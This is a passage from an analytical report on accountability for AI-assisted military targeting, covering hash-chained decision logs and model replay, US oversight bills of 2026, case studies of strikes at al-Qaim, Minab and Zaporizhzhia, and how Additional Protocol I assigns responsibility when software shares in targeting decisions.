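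The investigator works backwards from the attack order. The approval used a summary of the target file, and the file contained the note recording the doubts, so the doubts were lost when the language model summarized the file. A link in the record shows that a step used a document, but not that the document changed anyone's mind. Labelling a program an "agent" in the record also does not make it legally responsible.

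A graph can also show whether two apparent confirmations lead back to the same drone image. In the hypothetical city, the list was 87% right if the confirmations were independent but only 27% right if they shared an image. Tracing sources could soon matter in law too. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. An analyst's report might look like a non-AI source even though the analyst wrote it from an AI summary, so without provenance links nobody could tell whether a commander had complied.

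### Making changes visible

People who fear blame may be tempted to edit the record. A hash function helps to reveal this. It turns any text or file into a short string of characters, and even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different string. In a hash-chained log, the software calculates a hash for each entry from that entry and the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i)$$

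Here *r*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ∥ means joining the two, and *H* is the hash function. If someone changes the threshold entry from 0.80 to 0.85 after the strike, its hash no longer matches. Correcting that hash creates a mismatch in the next entry, and so on to the end of the log.

A person who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash, leaving no mismatch. Regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside the unit, such as an inspector general, makes such changes detectable. In 1995, the company Surety began printing a hash of its customers' records in *The New York Times* every week, so that anyone trying to rewrite the records would also have to change every library's copy of the newspaper. An armed force could publish its hashes in a similar way, since a hash does not reveal the text behind it.

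The chain protects whatever the system recorded, whether or not it is accurate. If an officer approves a target from a colleague's account, the log will preserve the colleague's name instead of the officer's. The chain also will not reveal an event that nobody logged.

### Running the software again

Replay means running the stored software on the stored data to see what it does. It requires the model file, the code that prepares images for the model, all settings and any instructions to a language model. Engineers then proceed in four steps:

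1. Restore the versions and data in the record.
2. Run them unchanged and check that the building scores 0.83 again.
3. Change one input, for example by removing the intercept.
4. Compare the new score with the threshold.

If the score falls to 0.58 without the intercept, the software would not have nominated the building without it. Engineers need the scores of all 212 nominations from that day, not just this file, to find out how far the building would have dropped under another ranking.

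The check in step 2 often fails. The supplier may have updated the model without changing its name, or withdrawn it. After the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, an investigator examining a strike from the spring of 2026 might need a version of Claude that the armed forces no longer run. If the model ran on the supplier's own servers, the customer may never have had a copy to store.

A language model's output can also vary from run to run. Even when engineers switch off random word selection, small differences in how computers schedule their arithmetic can alter the result. If engineers ran the file 100 times and the summary mentioned the missing vehicles in 30 of those runs, they could estimate how likely the omission was, but they would still need the original log to know which summary the commander got.

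Missing data are the hardest problem to repair. Newer recordings may have overwritten the drone video, and a database search today will return reports that arrived after the strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told a congressional hearing that complex systems can make it hard to reconstruct how a recommendation came about, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). He wanted policymakers to ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards.

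An analyst's judgment can't be rerun, because an analyst who looks at the image again already knows that civilians died. The notes the analyst made at the time are therefore harder to replace than the record of what the software did.

### The geospatial agency's label

Little is publicly known about the logs that targeting systems keep. The US military admitted to Airwars that it could not tell whether a 2024 strike in Iraq had relied on AI, which suggests that at least some records did not connect software to strikes.

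The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, puts a template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around intelligence products made by AI. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that this label includes a matrix showing whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the product. Software fills in the label from information about each product. Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said that commanders need this knowledge to assess the product and perhaps ask more questions. The agency did not release the template or its full wording.

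The label is useful to a commander before a decision. It describes the product, while a decision log describes what particular people did with it. If three officers receive the same labelled image, the label can't show which of them opened it or whether the image affected the attack. The label can also get lost when an analyst copies the detection into a new file. A log could include the label as a field, and a provenance graph would keep it attached to any later documents that drew on the image.

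Whitworth's phrase for these products, "no human hands", is also true only of the last steps. A reader who takes it literally may stop looking for the people who chose the categories, the training images and the threshold.

### American rules and proposals in 2026

A 2021 Pentagon memo sets out six general tenets for responsible AI, including oversight and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets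 are in a memo, not a department instruction.

*The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes a related duty for intelligence agencies. A section of the 2026 defence policy act, which was about to pass Congress at the time, requires agency heads to track and evaluate how well their AI performs. An agency could report that a model is right 90% of the time without keeping any record that explains an individual strike.

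The most detailed proposal on records is a U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. Adam Schiff introduced it on 8 June 2026, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. It would require "records of target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" in enough detail for a review after an engagement. It would also require screens to distinguish the actions a person must perform from those the weapon will perform.

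That wording would cover much of the sample record, but the clause does not mention what the screen displayed or who set the threshold. The bill also does not define "decision logic", which for a neural network could mean a stored copy of the model or just a paragraph about how such models work. Officials would have to verify that a system has secure logging before fielding it, but the bill exempts weapons that can attack only targets a person has selected. The bill might therefore require records from software that ranks targets for a person without requiring anyone to check beforehand that the software can keep them.

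Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares this bill with others from the same months and finds that they give little guidance on what to keep. Mark Kelly's bill, for instance, requires that records relating to targeting decisions be kept. The House version of the annual defence policy bill would have the Pentagon update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, with auditability and traceability requirements that also cover software meant to influence the use of force. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed that version on 22 July, eight days after a Senate vote to begin debate on the Senate's own version failed.

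Both chambers' versions would also collect reports of AI incidents. The Senate committee's repository would cover system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Such a collection can reveal a fault that recurs across many units, but it contains only what somebody recognised as a failure. If the damage assessment calls the clinic a destroyed command post, the strike is recorded as a success, and only a log that covers every decision will contain evidence to the contrary.

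### Obstacles to keeping the record

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle, because a full record shows where intercepts came from and what score an enemy has to stay below to avoid being targeted. Armed forces can restrict the record to investigators with security clearance and deposit hashes of it with an outside body, so that they can later prove nobody has altered it since. That proof is unlikely to satisfy a court or a bereaved family if they cannot read the record itself.

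The evidence may also be spread among several companies. Just Security cites a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, that a government version of xAI's Grok contributed to workflows in Palantir's Maven Smart System during the Iran war. An investigator might need the model's version from xAI and a record of the display from Palantir. Contracts could oblige suppliers to keep old versions and announce changes. Newer platforms make logging easier in one respect, because a single platform can log steps that once happened between separate systems. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes Stanley as saying that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

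According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency shares data, models and detections with partners for use in their existing tools, which NGA's own logs may not cover. The problem is worse with a foreign ally, which may send coordinates but refuse to name the source. The ally could keep its own record and send a reference number and a hash of that record with the coordinates. Joint investigators could later request the record and use the hash to check that it is the original.

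If jamming cuts a crew off from headquarters, their equipment can log locally and upload the entries later, unless it is destroyed first. The record also depends on accurate clocks. If one system logs sending a warning at 14:49 and another logs the approval at 14:51, a three-minute error in either clock makes it impossible to tell which came first.

The volume of data is a smaller problem than it seems. If each of the 6,700 nominations in the hypothetical city came with six images of 20 megabytes, all the images would fit on a one-terabyte drive. Continuous video takes more space. A camera recording five megabits per second produces 54 gigabytes a day, so 1,000 drones would produce 54 terabytes a day. An armed force could keep all the data behind each nomination and a random sample of the rest. It needs the sample to study what the software missed.

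Staff time limits record-keeping more than storage does. The same sworn declaration refers to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. At that pace, the software has to write most of the record, leaving people to type only their reasons and objections. Somebody must also maintain the archive. In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general found that funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm, Military Times reports.

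### Logs and the last person who clicked

A log can make it easier to blame the wrong person. Software records that a commander spent 40 seconds on a decision, while a designer's choice to hide doubts about the target behind a button may be recorded only in an old email. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report mainly about civil emergencies, warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system and that audit trails may show control only on paper. Staff who know that investigators will read the log may also try to look careful in it by leaving files open longer and pasting in cautious phrases.

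The warning applies most to logs that begin at the approval. If the record also shows who decided on the threshold, the screen layout and the model update, and when, the commander is one of several people with decisions to explain. Records can also protect people. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that accountability is clearer when people can prove that they met their reasonable duties of control. Here the image analyst can prove that they asked for another drone pass. The commander can prove that the first screen did not show the doubts, but cannot prove that pressing "details" was too much to expect.

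Armed forces could also separate the use of logs to prevent errors from their use to assign blame. Under international rules, air accident investigations aim only to prevent accidents and leave blame to other proceedings, partly so that crews will speak openly. A military version could not shield anyone from prosecution for a war crime, but it could keep routine reviews of reading times from promotion boards, so staff would have less reason to pad those times.

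Finally, investigators can read more than one file. A forty-second decision looks careless in the record of a single strike. But if the log also shows that the commander had to decide on all 212 nominations in an eight-hour shift, the commander had an average of two minutes and 16 seconds for each, even without breaks. The investigator would then have to ask who set that pace, and why the operations officer lowered the threshold and lengthened the list.

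## Three strikes and how the machine's part was investigated

The investigator of the hypothetical command post could read a nearly complete log. Outsiders asking what software did in three real strikes have much less evidence. For al-Qaim in Iraq, they have two statements from a military spokesperson. For Minab in Iran, they have a UN report and officials' accounts of an unpublished American inquiry, and for Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, they have wreckage.

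### Al-Qaim, February 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked Iranian forces and allied militias in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three US troops in Jordan. Central Command (CENTCOM) said it had struck more than 85 targets with more than 125 precision munitions. In al-Qaim, a town near the Syrian border, the American strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His brother told Airwars that he had been standing a few metres from a parked car when a strike hit it.

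The death is the best-established part of the case. According to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), the US military said in late 2024 that two civilian deaths were "more likely than not", and in July 2025 it confirmed that one man had died. A condolence letter to the family, dated 29 January 2025, names al-Rawi. The main evidence against his civilian status is a Facebook post that listed him among the dead of a militia brigade. Most other sources in Airwars's incident file describe him as a civilian. The military had no obvious reason to accept a civilian death it could have denied, so its admission is more persuasive than the post.

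The evidence that AI had a part in the strike is much weaker. Later that February, Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg, "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." Airwars and The Independent both report that she said Project Maven's algorithms had helped to identify that night's targets. In the sentence they quote, she speaks more generally and doesn't say which targets, or how many. An unnamed American official also said that a few targets had appeared only as the mission began, and those may have been added to the list in some other way. The claim that software helped to choose the target near al-Rawi is therefore an inference from a remark about the whole operation.

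In March 2026 the two news organisations asked CENTCOM whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that after a comprehensive internal investigation there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said of the 85 strikes Moore had described, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85."

If investigators had traced the target back to the person who proposed it, CENTCOM would know whether it was one of Moore's targets, and "no indication" would be a finding. If CENTCOM can't tell whether the strike belonged to a group in which AI assisted, it can't have ruled AI out. Both statements can be true only if "no indication" means that the investigators didn't come across any AI, perhaps because they never looked for it. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments, says the assessments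 have not examined the technology used to choose targets. Their main purpose is to establish whether civilians were harmed.

The second statement is also puzzling on its own, because the spokesperson dated the strike to the night of the operation. Perhaps CENTCOM knows that the strike was part of the operation but not which targets Maven helped to identify, or perhaps it can't say which target the weapon was meant for. American forces said that a secondary explosion had caused some of the damage, and residents told Reuters that armed groups stored weapons in the neighbourhood. An investigator needs to know who or what nominated the car if it was the target, or needs the file on the weapons store if al-Rawi died in an attack on one.

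Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the statement implies the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments and can't trace the intelligence behind a target. Her reading is reasonable, but the records may exist in a system that neither the spokesperson nor the civilian harm reviewers consulted. In that case, "no way of knowing" would be an overstatement, because someone with access could still find the answer.

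CENTCOM also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of collateral damage. That finding covers how people checked the target, but not how it came to their attention. Even if analysts follow every rule when they vet a target that software proposed, the strike can still kill a bystander.

A target number that connects the weapon's aim point to the target's file, and the file to whatever first proposed the target, would settle whether software originated the option. Software would have done so if the earliest entry were a Maven detection. If the earliest entry were an informant's report from a week before any detection, software could at most have confirmed what someone had already suggested. A list of the targets Moore had in mind, if one exists, would be a quicker check. Without either the target number or the list, a full file on al-Rawi's death would not answer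 the question.

### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound, on land that had once belonged to it. The fullest account of the American inquiry is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources, unnamed officials directly involved in the inquiry, say that two American Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds.

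The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Within days of the strike, Reuters reported that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). CENTCOM then appointed a general from outside the command to lead a formal investigation (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months.

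In mid-October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were telling Pentagon staff that the report would not come out before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Hegseth said on 20 October, in an exchange posted by the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026), "There's still an investigation ongoing, and when it's time to release it, we will." On 22 November, the Russian regional site 72news.ru, in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), still described the causes of the strike as undisclosed.

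The House defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft contains similar language. Under the House wording, the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still going on.

### How many people died at Minab

The best-supported death toll for Minab is 156. In April the prosecutor there gave a breakdown, which DeCamp (2026) repeats in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. A UN fact-finding mission apparently reached the same total. According to *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), an Associated Press article published by the Los Angeles Times, the mission's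 report attributes at least 178 deaths to two American strikes, 22 of them at a sports centre in the town of Lamerd. That leaves 156 for Minab, which YAC News also reports in *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026).

Other totals are less precise or come from the first weeks. In March, the UN human rights chief spoke of "a reported 168" dead, a number that Iranian state media also used, according to OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) and the Associated Press. The International Commission of Jurists (2026) said at least 175. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, three more than the prosecutor's 120 pupils. None of the accounts explains the difference. The prosecutor is an Iranian official, and the UN mission may have relied partly on Iranian figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence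 than two independent counts would be.

### What went wrong at Minab

According to Bloomberg's sources, American intelligence had recorded the site as a military compound years earlier, and nobody corrected the entry when part of the site became a school. The claim that the entry was outdated can be checked against commercial satellite images, which show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting.

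The UN mission's account is different. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission concluded the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and was reckless in failing to verify this properly. The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile.

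Both explanations could be true, since a report of a commander's visit would seem more credible if the database already listed the building as military. But an outdated entry would lead an investigator to whoever maintained the database and to the analyst's unread note, while a report about a commander would lead to whoever supplied it and whoever decided to trust it. Bloomberg's account doesn't mention a commander, and the inquiry's report would presumably show which piece of intelligence put the building on the list.

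AI's role is also uncertain. Officials told Bloomberg that the site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, went into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. They didn't say whether the recommendation came from an algorithm or from staff who had used Maven to compare targets. Software helped originate the attack if an algorithm moved the building up the list, but if Maven only displayed the list, the same outdated entry could have reached the commander on paper. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a vision model mistook the school for a military building; people had classified it as one years before. Other reports say that Maven included Anthropic's Claude during the war, but they don't show that Claude handled this file.

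According to the officials, some CENTCOM personnel relied too much on Maven and assumed that it would flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they did. If the officials are right, this was a form of automation bias called an error of omission. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

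Palantir's reply may be correct and consistent with what the officials said, because a program can meet its contract while its users believe it does more. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to one person familiar with the matter. This suggests that Maven did not do such checks before, or did them less thoroughly. An investigator could ask what users had learned from the training material and the screens about checks on old data.

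Outdated data caused similar mistakes before machine learning. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers had located the wrong building, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake lacked the embassy's current address. Minab may have differed in the speed of targeting. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven did in several minutes much of the list preparation that had once taken staff hours. People who spend hours on a list have more chances to check a recent photograph, though nobody has shown that anyone would have done so here.

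Staff cuts probably mattered too. Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that assess civilian harm, and CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from such a unit reviewed the Minab site, though such reviews had become routine. At ten minutes per target, the one remaining specialist would have needed 167 hours, or about four working weeks, to review 1,000 targets, while a team of ten would have needed about two days. Officials said it was unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the school, but the playground was visible in satellite images.

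### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

In Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The New York Times investigated the attack. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage believe people programmed the drone to fly to this station and its software then chose what to hit there, most likely propane tanks.

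The conclusion rests on several physical findings, each of which supports only part of it. Nobody has produced a flight log or a Russian order.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, and no radio signals from the group of drones | No pilot steered the drone by radio | Whether it chose an object or flew to fixed coordinates |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer | The drone could analyse images in flight | What the computer was analysing |
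| Stored images of terrain | It navigated by landmarks | How it selected the point to hit |
| Code listing types of target, such as propane tanks | Its makers had trained it to recognise and attack such objects | Whether it had recognised one before it hit the wall |

The code is the strongest of these findings. A drone that only had to reach fixed coordinates would not need a category for propane tanks or training to attack them. The missing antenna rules out the common setup in which a pilot selects a target by radio and software handles only the last part of the flight. An antenna can break off in an explosion, but some of the drones used in these tests came down intact, and the Greek newspaper Proto Thema reports in *Πόλεμος στην Ουκρανία* that none of the roughly six drones in the group gave off radio signals. Software therefore probably selected the target, although nobody observed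 the selection.

It is less certain how much of the evidence comes from the drone that killed the three people. Kramer describes the computer in this attack as unencrypted and readable, and the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа, in *Руски дрон с изкуствен интелект сам избрал целта си*, also reports a camera and a minicomputer in its wreckage. But The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the modules came from the wreckage of other drones. The Times reporters saw debris from two drones of this kind, and Nvidia confirmed from their photographs that the computer was a Jetson Orin. Nvidia could not tell which drone the computer came from or what it had done in flight.

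Russia does not appear to have replied publicly to these findings. Experts who accept them describe the drone differently. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* also reports that she does not consider such technology fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the drone "a preprogrammed tool" that its makers had trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

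These descriptions are consistent if the human choices are separated from the software's task. People chose the city, the petrol station and the types of object that the drone would look for. The software only had to find one of those objects once the drone arrived. People therefore also made any judgement about whether it was lawful to attack a petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials say that Russia had also aimed at pumps and tanks at petrol stations in other tests, so a software error is unlikely to explain this attack.

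The software may not have made the mistake that determined who died. The drone hit a wall, so the deaths could have resulted from poor steering after a correct recognition, from a wrong recognition, or from an obstacle the drone did not detect. To tell which happened, investigators would need the computer's last images and any labels the software had assigned to them. But an accurate hit on propane tanks might have killed more people.

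### What each kind of evidence can reach

The three investigations answered different parts of the question of who decided.

| | Proposal | Judgement | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaim: official statements | Unknown, because CENTCOM has not connected the strike to a source | CENTCOM found no errors in the vetting but published no file | The US military, with no individual named |
| Minab: journalism and inquiries | An old classification, possibly a report about a commander, then a recommendation of unclear origin | Missed checks, and reliance on warnings that Maven did not give | US forces, according to the UN and unnamed officials, with no individual named |
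| Zaporizhzhia: physical remains | People chose the station, and software probably chose the object | No direct evidence | Russian forces, with no unit or individual named |

Of these sources, only official records could answer all three parts. At al-Qaim they did not, because either nobody had linked the strike to the source of the target or nobody looked for the link. The armed force that carried out the attack controls the records and can decide when outsiders see them. The Minab report shows how long outsiders can wait, even when investigators have finished most of the work.

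Journalists can learn about judgements that no log would contain, such as a CENTCOM officer's expectation that Maven would flag old intelligence, which the officer had no reason to type into the software. But the officials who told Bloomberg about such expectations may want to protect colleagues or draw attention to the staff cuts, and Palantir has a product to defend. Satellite images support the claim that the classification was out of date, while the claim about over-reliance depends on what the officials said.

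Wreckage can help show what a machine was able to do if the relevant software was on board. The Molniya carried its target-recognition program, so investigators recovered it with the wreckage. A Tomahawk carries no copy of Maven, so fragments from Minab could help identify the missile and its owner but would not show how the school got onto a target list. As a result, outsiders know more about the software in an improvised Russian drone than about Maven's role in the two American strikes, although the United States has published far more about Maven.

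The Ukrainian investigators were also lucky that the module was not encrypted, which let them read its terrain images and target categories, as Katola (2026) notes in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. If it had been encrypted, they could still have inferred from the camera, the commercial computer and the lack of an antenna that no pilot was steering by radio, but they would have had little basis for saying what the drone was looking for. The findings also come from one side in a war, which has reasons to stress the danger of Russian weapons. Ukraine could reduce that problem without Russia's help by letting an independent laboratory copy and examine the module.

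## Who is responsible when a decision is shared

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, puts its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The United States and Israel have not ratified the treaty, but most lawyers regard these duties as customary law that binds every state.

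The law must identify the people who have these duties, both before and after an attack. Beforehand, each of them has to know that checking the target is their job. In the command-post case, the analyst and the commander may each have left it to the other. Afterwards, a court needs a human defendant, because it can't try a program. In Article 57, "those who" most naturally means people, although one could argue that the article describes an analysis without specifying who or what must perform it. Even if a program performed the analysis very well, somebody would have to make sure that it was good enough for the particular attack.

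### Who plans or decides

Several people in the command-post case settled something that led to the attack.

| Person | What they settled | Do they "plan or decide"? |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Authorised the attack | Yes |
| Operations officer | Refused another drone pass | Probably, because the refusal concerned this building |
| Operations officer | Lowered the threshold two days earlier | Arguable |
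| Analyst | Passed the nomination on | Probably, as part of planning |
| Legal adviser | Gave advice with two conditions | Probably not, because the commander could reject it |
| Release officer | Authorised the new model version | Doubtful |
| Developer | Chose the model's categories | Probably not |
| Crew | Carried out the attack | No, but they must stop if the target turns out to be civilian |

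Lowering the threshold is the hardest act to classify. On a narrow reading, planning an attack requires a particular target, and the operations officer had none in mind when lowering the threshold. On a broad reading, an officer who decides how strong the evidence must be helps to plan every attack that depends on that decision. The broad reading fits the effects better, because a lower threshold can add thousands of buildings to the list, as it did in the hypothetical city. The same argument applies to whoever chose the ranking criterion, if analysts only had time to open the top-ranked files.

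States have disagreed about how far down the ranks these duties reach. When Switzerland ratified the Protocol in 1982, it declared that they bound only commanders at battalion level or above, a reservation it withdrew in 2005. Quéguiner (2006) takes a wider view in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, which he wrote in his own name while he was a legal adviser at the ICRC. He argues that each link in a chain of decision-making has its own level of liability. In his view, intelligence services are liable for unreliable information, while planners and commanders are liable if they have reliable information and still decide wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith.

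Software is hard to place in that chain because a vision model does some of an intelligence service's work but can't be held responsible for it. Responsibility for an unreliable output would have to fall on the people who tested, configured or supplied the model. Article 57 also imposes a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Quéguiner stresses that this duty applies independently and covers activities before an attack, such as troop movements. It could apply to an officer who sets a threshold during a campaign, even if that officer planned no particular attack. It is much harder to apply to a developer who chose the categories in peacetime, perhaps for a customer in another country.

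The crew have a duty of their own, because the article requires that an attack stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Quéguiner gives the example of an aircrew who have orders to destroy a command centre and then see a protective emblem on it. They must suspend the attack, report what they saw and ask for confirmation. In 1999 a NATO pilot who had already released a bomb noticed a church beside his target and steered the bomb into nearby woods. A crew can't assume that everyone before them was right, even if a program gave the target a high score.

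### What the state answers for

Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state at war is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". If the bombed building was a clinic, the state can't avoid responsibility by showing that a vision model picked it, because its soldiers fielded the model, approved the nomination and dropped the bomb. The state's responsibility doesn't depend on how much the analyst, the commander and the software each contributed.

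A claimant still has to show that the state broke the law, and the deaths alone don't prove that, because Article 57 requires only feasible effort. The claimant would have to show, for example, that another drone pass was possible and that the armed force refused a request for one. It wouldn't matter which officer refused, but somebody has to know that the request existed. Shared decisions therefore cause few problems for state responsibility, but missing records can defeat a claim.

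If an ally's software nominated the building as a target, responsibility also depends on what each state did. The state whose crew dropped the bomb would still be responsible for its own checks. The ally might be responsible for knowingly passing on bad information, but that would be hard to prove without the ally's logs.

A state may pay for harm it says it did not intend. The United States called the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade a mistake and agreed to pay China $28 million for the damage to the building. Most bereaved families have no government with that much influence, and foreign states are usually immune from lawsuits in national courts. The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2022) that states should pay for civilian harm in war even when it results from lawful acts. Families might still want to know who or what chose the target, but they could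 get compensation before anyone had worked that out.

### Criminal liability and what each person knew

Sharing a decision affects individual criminal liability most, because that liability depends on what one person knew and intended. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A commander who honestly believed that the clinic was a command post did not intend to attack a clinic, and that belief can be a defence even if it was unreasonable.

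In the command-post case, the relevant knowledge was scattered. The image analyst knew the vehicles had left, and the operations officer knew the analyst wanted another look. The legal adviser knew the advice depended on there being no civilians. The vision model had scored "clinic" at 0.44, which perhaps nobody read. The commander knew the summary, the score and the rank. A criminal court can't combine what different people knew and convict one person of having known all of it.

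Some courts accept a lower standard than intent. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of General Stanislav Galić, that attacking civilians "wilfully" can include doing so recklessly, which means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway. On that standard, the operations officer may be at greater legal risk than the commander, because the officer had lowered the threshold and knew that a colleague doubted the target. But the officer didn't order the attack, so a prosecutor would also have to prove a criminal contribution to it. The commander could be reckless too if they didn't press the "details" button because they wanted to avoid learning of any doubts. The log shows that they didn't press it, but it doesn't record their reason.

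Knowledge was scattered in this way before machine learning. The Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor set up a committee to review NATO's bombing campaign, including the strike on the Chinese embassy. The committee thought the aircrew should not answer for a wrong target that others had given them. It also thought that holding senior leaders criminally responsible would be inappropriate, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Software adds places where information can get lost, and it gives a defendant a plausible reason for having believed the wrong thing.

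### What a superior should have known

Command responsibility concerns superiors who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. The commander who approved the attack answers for that approval directly. Command responsibility would apply, for example, to the general in charge of that commander.

Under the Protocol, superiors can be responsible if they knew of a breach, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that one was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures against it. The International Criminal Court's statute applies a stricter test to military commanders, who are liable if they "should have known" in the circumstances. Both tests require wrongdoing by a subordinate. As the lawyer Alessandra Spadaro put it in the title of a 2023 article, a weapon is no subordinate, and neither is a targeting program. If the commander made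 an honest mistake and so committed no crime, the general cannot be held responsible for a subordinate's crime.

The Protocol uses the term "breach", which is wider than "crime". A commander who fails to verify a target breaches Article 57 even without criminal intent, and a general who tolerates this could face discipline. Records can put a superior on notice. If ten reviews have found that the software labels clinics as command posts, a general who lets units approve its nominations in 40 seconds can't easily claim ignorance. A general might respond by not commissioning reviews, but that is risky because the standard includes what a superior "should have known".

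The general may also have planned the attack in the sense of Article 57. If the general ordered the unit to get through 212 nominations in a shift, that order is the general's own act, and questioning it doesn't require proof that a subordinate committed a crime.

### What a reasonable commander may rely on

Lawyers judge a commander's decision by comparing it with what a reasonable military commander would have done. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, describes such a commander as trained and competent, and acting in good faith in similar conditions on the information known at the time. Courts can't use hindsight. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had wrongly feared that Soviet troops were close behind his army, but the tribunal judged him on the situation as it had appeared to him.

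A commander must still use the information that is available. In the Galić case, the tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The commander could have seen the doubts about the command post with one click on "details", and a reasonable commander would probably have done so before bombing a building in a town. If the interface had hidden the doubts completely, the criticism would fall on the people who designed and accepted it.

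Commanders have long relied on sources they can't fully inspect. Few could explain how a radar separates an aircraft from a flock of birds, and many never meet the informants whose reports they read. Quéguiner accepts that planners can't be expected to have personal knowledge of every target. So not knowing how a neural network calculates a score doesn't by itself make it unreasonable to rely on that score, especially if the file contains dated evidence the commander can assess.

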